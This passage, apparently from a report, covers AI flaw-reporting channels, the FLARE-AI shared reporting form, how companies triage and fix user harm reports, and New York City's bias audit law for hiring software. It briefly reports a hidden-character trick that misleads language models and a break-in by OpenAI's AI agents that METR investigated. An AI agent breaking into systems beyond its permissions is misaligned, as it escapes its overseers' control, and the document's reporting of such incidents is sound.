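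These figures describe what companies promise, and neither Piao and colleagues nor Longpre and colleagues measured how often people who report problems get an answer. People who hunt for security flaws regularly complain of late replies, little feedback and arguments over how serious a flaw is. One research team told several companies that the same hidden-character trick could mislead their language software, but it received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. The team had an attack that the companies could reproduce, so users who have only a few screenshots are unlikely to get a better response.

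A company could publish how many reports it receives, what share it answers and how long it usually takes to reply. People with a problem to report would then know whether a channel was worth using, and outsiders could see whether the company answered complaints about bias more slowly than complaints about security.

### One report for many companies

A flaw in one language model often also affects competitors' models. Several companies have policies that allow them to share flaw reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass these reports to their rivals. The person who discovered the flaw therefore has to find and fill in each company's form separately.

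An earlier paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed three changes. Researchers should write up flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules while testing. AI companies should accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer researchers a legal safe harbour. A shared system should then send each report to everyone it concerns.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that system. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People reporting a flaw first state on a form whether it has already hurt someone, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs them to the proper authorities and ends, because even possessing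 the evidence can be a crime.

Reporters must fill in only six fields but can complete up to 30, a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and companies, which wanted every detail. The system produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can keep it private or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

The definition of a flaw is deliberately broad, covering behaviour that breaks a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. A biased set of pictures could qualify, so testers could use the form to submit many of the reports that bounty programmes reject. Companies that receive these reports could still rule them out of scope.

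Sending a report to many organisations before any of them has fixed the flaw also gives attackers more places to steal it from. This matters much more for a security hole than for a stereotype, which nobody needs to keep secret, so the two may need different rules on timing. Small developers may lack the staff to connect their systems to the new format. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

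## How companies interpret user reports and decide what to fix

Once a report reaches the right company, it competes with other work for staff time. Somebody has to sort it, reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, find a person who can change the system, and check that the change worked. A report can get lost at any of these steps without anyone deciding to reject it.

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. One had tested a training chatbot with a range of people. A young Black woman found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. The team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies. Seventeen of the 19 had similar trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

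Suppose the same complaint arrives after release, as nine reports in a monthly batch of 500.

### Sorting and reproducing the reports

The nine users may describe the problem differently. One presses a thumbs-down button, another picks "unhelpful" from a menu, and a third tells customer support that the chatbot talks to them like a child. Software that groups reports by their wording could put these three in separate groups, and ranking the groups by size would then put each one near the bottom.

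Most of the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed collected feedback from users, but six questioned the value of simple signals such as thumbs-down ratings. One worked on legal research, where an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and a rating doesn't show which one occurred. Some teams add a menu of reasons for being dissatisfied, but they list the reasons they expect, so an unexpected harm may have no entry.

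Other complaints come through customer support. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that teams often rely on support channels or routine user research, neither of which was designed to find harms. More recent studies report that some teams now work with customer service and moderation staff to include users' reports in their audits, and that some keep internal databases of failures.

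The number of reports is also a problem. One of the 12 practitioners in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues could check thousands of data labels with simple statistics, but didn't know how to find the most valuable information in thousands of audit reports and wanted software to help. A team that uses such software should still read a random sample of the smallest groups of reports, because a harm to a small group of people will usually produce few complaints.

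An engineer then tries to reproduce the problem. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so a failed attempt may be only weak evidence against the report. If 1 reply in 20 is patronising, an engineer who sends the message five times has a 77% chance of missing the problem. The engineer would need to send it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Bounty policies that exclude problems nobody can reproduce reliably would therefore rule out many real faults.

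### Why a majority vote hides the problem

Suppose the engineer reproduces a patronising reply and the team has to decide whether it is harmful. Because asking many people seems fair, the team shows the reply to 100 raters, six of whom belong to the group the complaints came from.

| Raters | Number | Flagged the reply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Everyone else | 94 | 2 | 2% |
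| All raters | 100 | 7 | 7% |

The reply passes by majority vote, 93 to 7. Even if all six raters from the group had flagged it, there would have been only eight flags and it would still have passed. A reply that offends only this group will therefore always pass. Smaller panels don't help, since 73% of panels of five drawn at random from these raters would include nobody from the group.

Majority voting works better on questions of fact, where a lone dissenter has probably clicked the wrong button, so teams that label data learn to distrust dissenters. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues that in ordinary crowdsourcing "you would throw away a person" who always contradicts the others, but that in an audit this may be the only person who noticed the problem. All 12 practitioners found it hard to combine users' reports, and one thought that a few reports of harm might outweigh a hundred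 favourable ones.

### What six people can establish

Six people are too few to show what share of the whole group would object. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (5/6), n is the number of people (6), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.70 ± 0.27, or roughly 44% to 97%, so the team shouldn't announce that 83% of the group finds the reply patronising.

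It can conclude that this group and the other raters judged the reply very differently. The same formula gives the others a range of about 1% to 7%, far below 44%. If group membership made no difference, these six people would account for at least five of the seven flags only about once in 600,000 tries.

That calculation assumes the team chose the group in advance, as it did here because of the complaints. A team that compares many groups will find some differences by chance. Suppose two of the six and five of the other 94 had flagged the reply. Two or more of the seven flags would fall in a group of six by chance about 5.5% of the time, so a team that checked 20 groups of this size should expect about one false alarm.

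The interval also treats the six raters as a random sample of their group. If they are all friends of one employee, they may share opinions that other members don't, and the formula can't correct for that. The raters judged only one reply, so to find out how often the chatbot patronises people, the team would have to collect many replies and have people from the group judge those too.

The team could recruit 30 more people from the group. If 25 of them flagged the reply, the total would be 30 out of 36, and the interval would narrow to 68%–92%. But if the repair is cheap, the team needn't wait for this, because even at 44%, the bottom of the original range, nearly half the group would find the reply patronising. More evidence is worth the delay when a repair is expensive or might make the chatbot worse for other people.

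### Keeping disagreement visible

The easiest improvement is to report each group's result and size beside the overall result. A team could also agree beforehand to investigate whenever the lower end of any group's interval is above a set level, such as 20%. The five flags would then trigger an investigation, even though the overall 7% would not.

Raters' reasons matter as much as their votes, because an explanation can make further votes unnecessary. For example, if one rater in 100 recognises a phrase as an old insult, the team can look it up. One practitioner in the 2023 study wanted to collect explanations of why users saw a problem, but had no efficient way to combine them with the numbers.

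Teams still need to remove careless raters, but they can do so without removing people just because they disagree with the others. They can include a few questions with obvious answers, or show the same reply twice and see whether the rater's judgement changes. A rater who passes these checks and still disagrees with everybody is probably giving a sincere opinion.

A company that can't ask raters about their backgrounds can instead look for raters who disagree with the majority on the same replies. If two people each flagged 10 of 200 replies at random, they would have half a reply in common on average. If they have eight in common, they are probably reacting to the same thing, and the team can read those eight replies without knowing who the raters are. This method can't help someone who is the only member of their group on the panel.

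Companies also need to keep the number of people who object separate from how badly the problem could hurt them. Practitioners disagree about which should come first, including those who tried the agent-assisted audit tool. Multiplying the two can hide a rare but serious harm, much as a majority vote can. On a severity scale of 1 to 5, a fault that slightly annoys 10,000 users (severity 1) scores 10,000, while one that leads five users to take the wrong medicine (severity 5) scores 25. A company could avoid this by setting a severity level at which one confirmed case triggers an urgent review.

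### Finding the cause and someone to fix it

In conventional software, a failed test often shows which part needs repair. A chatbot product combines a model with written instructions, settings that control how varied its replies are, and often a search system that finds documents for it to use. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that the cause may be "the combination of these six things", which takes a separate set of tests to discover. If each of six parts has two options, there are 64 combinations. At 59 replies per combination, somebody would have to judge 3,776 replies. Changing one part at a time requires far fewer replies, but it can miss a problem that only a combination causes.

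Most of these practitioners used another company's model through an API, so they couldn't retrain it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues describe how this divides both knowledge and responsibility between the two companies. The developer may never see data from the product's users, and the company selling the product may know little about how the developer built the model, so neither can easily investigate the whole problem alone.

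A team can also measure a problem without deciding how to respond to it. One practitioner's team scored its product for "groundedness", meaning how well the documents it found supported its answers. The practitioner asked what would happen if the score were 0.5, and the best answer was that the team would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product.

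Another practitioner avoids this by listing what must not happen, turning the list into requirements, and linking every test to one of them, so that a failed test shows which requirement the product didn't meet. For the training chatbot, one requirement might be that it never explains something the user has just shown they understand. An engineer could work on that more easily than on "patronising", although it wouldn't cover every way of being patronising.

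Problems found just before a launch are especially likely to go unfixed. The practitioner who used this method described colleagues deciding to release a product and deal with its problems later, which left "known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". A quick workaround may be better than waiting for a full repair. For example, one captioning team in the study by Holstein and colleagues used a neutral term for doctors and nurses.

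### Checking the repair

Suppose the team rewrites the chatbot's instructions and generates 30 replies, none of them patronising. If 1 reply in 20 was patronising before, the team would get this result 21% of the time even if the new instructions had no effect. A hundred clean replies would be much better evidence, since the team would get them by luck only about 0.6% of the time, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

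The team needs people from the affected group to judge the new replies, preferably including some who never saw the old version and don't know that the team has changed anything. Of the 94 raters outside the group, 92 saw nothing wrong with the old version, so their approval of the new one gives almost no evidence that the problem is fixed.

The team should also rerun tests for problems it has already fixed, because a change that improves one kind of reply can make another worse. For example, telling the system to explain less might please the people who complained but confuse beginners.

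### Obstacles inside the company

These difficulties would exist even if everyone at a company wanted to fix every problem. The 12 practitioners in the 2023 study also described obstacles that came from their employers' priorities.

All 12 practitioners said they needed clear metrics to persuade managers and colleagues. When developers asked one practitioner what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called distracting and counterproductive. Managers have good reason to want numbers, because they have to compare problems, decide when a team has collected enough reports, and guard against a colleague who quotes only the angriest users. Deng and colleagues suggest "tactical quantification", in which practitioners use numbers to argue for people the company would otherwise overlook. In the chatbot example,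 they could answer that 7% of raters objected, including five of the six from the group concerned, and then quote one of the five. It would be misleading to leave out the 7% or to hide that the group had only six raters.

Six practitioners raised the risk of bad publicity. On one team, users had looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. The team's leaders also worried that competitors would learn about its models' weaknesses. A company can fairly object that a shocking screenshot doesn't show how often the fault occurs. But another practitioner's company had begun auditing with users only after public pressure, so complete secrecy would remove one of the few reasons companies start. Deng and colleagues propose a deadline after which testers could go public. They also propose places where user auditors can organise, modelled on Turkopticon,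 a site where Mechanical Turk workers review the people who hire them.

Eight practitioners expected companies to put some users' problems ahead of others'. One said that if researchers at a major institute and one person at a community college both complained, the business team would have to put the researchers first. Another often argued with business teams because they sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's target audience. Companies depend on their largest customers, and a research group may also send better evidence. But a customer's importance doesn't affect how harmful an output is. A company could ask staff to rate a report's severity before they see who sent it, and to record a reason if they later change its priority.

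This preference for established users can perpetuate itself. One practitioner wanted to test language technology with marginalised communities, but the company's data scientists required large-scale evidence before they would approve studies with a new group. The company had none because it had never thought of these people as users. A company can't study every group, so it is reasonable to require some evidence first, but not evidence that only the study could provide. A small budget for exploratory work would help. Five flags from six people wouldn't satisfy those data scientists, but they would be a good reason to recruit 30 more.

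Privacy and trade secrets limit what practitioners can learn and share. One practitioner worried that user auditors might upload someone else's photograph for others to examine, or reveal another user's race or gender. Another worked at a company that feared it would help its competitors if it told testers too much about its language model. Protecting privacy benefits users as well as the company. If a manager learns that five of six people in a small group flagged a reply, the manager can usually guess correctly whether any one of them flagged it. A company could publish totals only for groups above a minimum size, but this would again hide the smallest groups.

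Employees who deal with outsiders may also put their jobs at risk. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

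Some studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed recommend ways for practitioners to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. Nobody has settled how journalists or nonprofits could support such whistleblowing in practice.

### How far other studies agree

The 12 practitioners all cared strongly about fairness and may have seen obstacles where their colleagues saw sensible priorities. But other research supports much of what they said. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) studied how 33 practitioners planned *disaggregated evaluations*, which measure a system's performance separately for each group. Those practitioners also had trouble choosing groups and described businesses putting customers ahead of marginalised people.

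More than 120 of the 161 studies in the 2026 review mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This shows that the complaint is widespread, but the figure counts studies rather than companies, and a study can mention a problem that only a few participants raised. The review also includes the 2023 study and several others by the same researchers, so it is not independent confirmation. Most of the studies looked at older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, and only nine had participants from Asia.

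*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) helps fill a gap by studying people who don't already support responsible AI (RAI) work. The researchers had planned to improve an organisation's RAI templates, checklists and audit processes, but they found that practitioners felt the processes had little to do with them and resisted using them. This suggests that an engineer who doesn't think a report concerns their model may not act on it, even if the company's leaders support the audit. The evidence comes from one organisation, where the researchers watched meetings, talked to developers and held only five semi-structured interviews.

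The problem of undefined goals also appears outside the United States. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) draws on 26 interviews across 23 countries and concludes that teams need agreed definitions of fairness, suitable metrics and formal processes. The study includes only about one person per country, so it can't show how countries differ.

Auditors have many tools for measuring a system but few for getting anyone to act on the results. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools and draws on interviews with 35 audit practitioners. It counts 184 tools for setting and managing standards and 116 for analysing performance, compared with 43 for discovering harms, 13 for advocacy and two for communicating results. It also cites an earlier survey in which over 65% of audit practitioners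 said the audited organisation had not committed to addressing problems within a set time. Better tools wouldn't necessarily secure that commitment. Companies that want to follow up on reports can use ordinary bug-tracking software, which a search for audit tools could easily miss.

All these interview samples are small, and most participants chose to take part. Of the 25 people who filled in the screening form for the 2023 study, 18 qualified and 12 participated. Deng and colleagues note that practitioners may be reluctant to admit flaws that their companies haven't made public. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues began with their own professional contacts, and van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports only ten interviews, which it says is because experts were hard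 to recruit for long sessions. This selection could make companies look better or worse than they are, since people whose employers ignore reports have more to complain about but may be less free to talk.

Interviews also can't establish what share of user reports leads to a fix. To measure that, researchers would need a company's records, so they could follow every report in a batch, including those that staff closed without an answer.

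## Bias audits of hiring software under New York City law

Companies can usually decide for themselves whether to audit a product and what to do with the results, but New York City limits that choice for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, employers may not use certain kinds of software to assess candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, though it doesn't require the software to pass.

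### What the law requires

The law covers *automated employment decision tools*, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, for decisions about hiring or promotion. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules say that this happens when an employer does one of three things:

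- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it had reached on other grounds.

These conditions concern how the employer uses the software, so the same tool may need an audit at one company and not at another. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight in a decision and two other criteria 30% each. If the employer changes the weights, which outsiders can't see, to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer applies, although the software has only slightly less influence.

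The employer has to arrange the yearly audit, even though it usually rents the software from a vendor. The city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere. The auditor must have no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

Auditors compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women and Asian men. The employer posts a summary on its website. It must also tell applicants in advance that it will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

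An employer that uses the software must tell applicants how to ask for another process, but doesn't have to provide one unless some other law requires it, for example because of a disability (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). DLA Piper overstates this when it describes a right to "opt out" of the software.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. It also gives applicants no right to sue.

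### The impact ratio

For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor first works out each group's *selection rate*, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The *impact ratio* then compares the groups:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most often selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

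Many tools score candidates and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who scored above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The median may be far from the score that decides who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The employer would correctly publish an impact ratio for women of 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is 5%, compared with 15% for men, a ratio of 0.33.

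### The four-fifths guideline

US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This is another name for disparate impact, which New York's financial regulator looked for in the Apple Card data. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can defend itself by showing that the job requires what the test measures, and employers can still lose a case when the ratio is higher.

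The guideline also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but choosing eight of the 20 applicants at random would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 65% of the time. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the guideline. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, though, and 800 more women would have advanced if women had been selected at the men's rate.

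Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the impact ratio but sets no minimum, so the 0.8 threshold has no legal force under it. However, an employer that publishes a lower figure gives evidence to people who might sue under other laws. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish an audit to comply with a city law.

The risk from federal regulators has probably fallen, because an April 2025 executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, calls the administration's policy an attack on a foundational civil rights protection and adds that the protection remains in the Civil Rights Act. Employers therefore face somewhat less risk when they publish a low ratio, and they have less reason to improve it.

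### What pooled data can hide

Employers that use the same tool may combine their records for an audit. This helps an employer that has too few applicants to calculate a meaningful ratio, but the combined ratio may not match any single employer's own ratio. In the invented example below, two employers use the same software.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
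| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 80 of 800 (10%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 1.25 |
| Pooled | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.83 |

The pooled ratio is above 0.8, and both employers could post it. But employer A selects women at half the rate of men and would have to select 30 more women to reach 0.8. Employer B selects men less often than women, giving men an impact ratio of 10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.8. Neither disparity is visible in the pooled ratio because B supplies 80% of the applicants and its higher selection rate for women offsets A's higher rate for men.

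Pooling data from several employers can also create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose employer C has 800 male and 200 female applicants and selects half of each group, while employer D has 200 male and 800 female applicants and selects a tenth of each group. The pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43, only because most of the women applied to employer D, which rejects 90% of applicants.

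An employer could prevent both mistakes by publishing its own numbers beside the pooled ones. Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained, and they add that in theory it could contain none. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue's tools seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.

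### What 155 students could find

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined applicant could find the required information. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the study covers mainly professional jobs. The students had an hour's training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

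They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible report or notice could be in any of seven situations:

- It doesn't use an automated tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
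- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It sends its notices to applicants by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

When an employer posts no audit report, outsiders can't tell whether it uses no hiring software or is illegally hiding a bad audit. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If only 20 did, the 18 reports would mean that 90% had complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 9%.

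The researchers also wrote to the employers, with help from the consumer group Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audit reports that the searches had missed. One had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs, an effect of the law that no published audit would reveal.

The documents were hard to find and recognise. Employers put them in page footers, in FAQs, or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Of the documents that students identified as possible audit reports, fewer than a third were.

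Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers also had a financial reason to keep bad results private. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost far more. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply when the researchers asked about it.

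Withholding reports can make low ratios look much less common than they are. If 40 employers commission audits, 20 get a ratio below 0.8, and 15 of those 20 don't publish their reports, the public sees 25 reports. Only five of these, or a fifth, show a low ratio, although half of all the audits found one.

### What auditors ran into

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In their experience, many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below the four-fifths guideline. Their accounts support the suspicion that employers publish selectively, although auditors who sell advice on reducing bias have a commercial reason to say that bias is common.

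Most interviewees approved of the law's purpose but thought the law worked badly. They objected most to the definition of a covered tool. While the city was drafting its rules, campaign groups warned that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt. The city kept those words, as software vendors and other industry representatives wanted.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law requires employers to obtain an audit but doesn't require vendors, who often hold the records, to hand them over. Confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors also made the data harder to get. One auditor said that a client's vendor had been the only real adversary and that the team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed.

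Auditors can also largely choose which records to use. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Suppose an employer hired for four jobs and women did badly in one. An audit of the other three would look fine, and readers might not be able to tell from the published table that the auditor had left anything out.

Some clients didn't know their applicants' race or sex, and one group argued that their software couldn't be biased because they had never collected this information. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess it, but interviewees said that some auditors inferred race and sex from names. One client had assumed that its applicants were half men and half women, like the US population. If 80 men and 20 women applied, and the client selected 40 men and 10 women, both groups would have a selection rate of 50%, and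 the impact ratio would be 1. Assuming 50 applicants of each sex would instead give rates of 80% and 20%, and an impact ratio of 0.25.

The interviewees disagreed about what independence means. Some audited clients and also advised them on reducing bias, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. No body licenses Local Law 144 auditors, and they don't face the strict limits that financial auditors in the United States do on selling other services to the companies they audit. A few employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor and counted it as independent.

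Some auditors said their audits changed how clients worked. They used the audits to persuade clients to keep better records or to give more employees a say in how the company used AI. Another auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with a belief that they must have sent the wrong data. The auditors were describing their own work, and their accounts don't show that applicants were treated more fairly.

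### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each giving the results for one tool and one position. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers kept copies. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

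| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date for the tool's first use that they could identify | 86% |
| No job or position that they could identify | 62% |

The first figure doesn't necessarily contradict Wright's nine ratios out of 386, because the two studies count different things. Wright's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and scattered at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one. The high share also shows that many employers publish unfavourable results, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation for missing reports.

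Some of the low ratios may be due to chance. Suppose a tool selects 30% of every group, and an audit covers 50 applicants from each of the seven racial and ethnic categories. Random variation alone would typically give the least successful group a ratio of around 0.55. If the same 350 applicants were split equally into men and women, the lower ratio would typically be about 0.88. Consistent with this, Gerchick and colleagues found that every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together. But in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the White group's, so chance is unlikely to account for all of them.

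A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law requires each group to be compared with the most successful one. The error arose mostly because auditors used different rules about which groups could serve as the comparison. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If such a group has the highest selection rate, one auditor may compare every other group with it, while another may ignore it. The exemption most often removes Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives from the results. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had used it to leave out a fifth of all the ratios in the reports they studied.

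Leaving out small groups avoids publishing numbers that are mostly noise, but the employer could still report how many people from each group applied and how many it selected. A regulator could then combine the counts from several years or employers, as long as it also looked at each year or employer separately.

Missing information about applicants causes more uncertainty than any of this. Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x applicants belong to no known group, then the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

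s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Both limits on a group's selection rate assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to it. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, and 100 more applicants haven't stated their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. The limits on their selection rate are 90 ÷ 300 = 0.30 and 190 ÷ 300 = 0.63, and dividing these by the men's rate of 0.5 gives a ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

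By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is very unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. These figures show that a reported ratio of 0.9 is weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8 when an audit leaves out many applicants, and several audits left out far more than they included. Neither figure estimates how many tools are biased.

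About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. In one report, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. A generator that ignores race and sex will give every group similar results, whatever the hiring tool does. In another report, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

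### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that a department spokesperson said it had received none. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and city agencies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

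The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, and tried to complain about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's website also didn't explain how to make such a complaint. The lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

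The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. One company could account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. The department made little use of experts in the city's Office of Technology and Innovation who could have helped with such reviews.

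The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, and all had published an audit. Even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller believes the law permits such investigations and that the department rarely tried them. The department's check of 32 companies suggests that it could at least review published audits without a complaint.

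The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and records, technical help with reviews, and monitoring of whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises if most applicants can't tell when they have something to complain about. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection.

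The department has gained capacity in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. Shortly before a City Council hearing on AI in October, Levine set out a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

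More staff and a determined commissioner could fix much of what the Comptroller criticised, but employers would still be able to decide whether the law applies to them, because its definition allows it. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), written in August, lists the same duties as before and says that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carries out the recommendations.

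The same paper describes an Illinois law in force since January 2026. Employers there violate civil rights law if they use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, or if they fail to tell employees about its use. Unlike New York City's law, the Illinois law forbids discriminatory effects but doesn't require a yearly audit that might reveal them.

### What applicants can notice and contest

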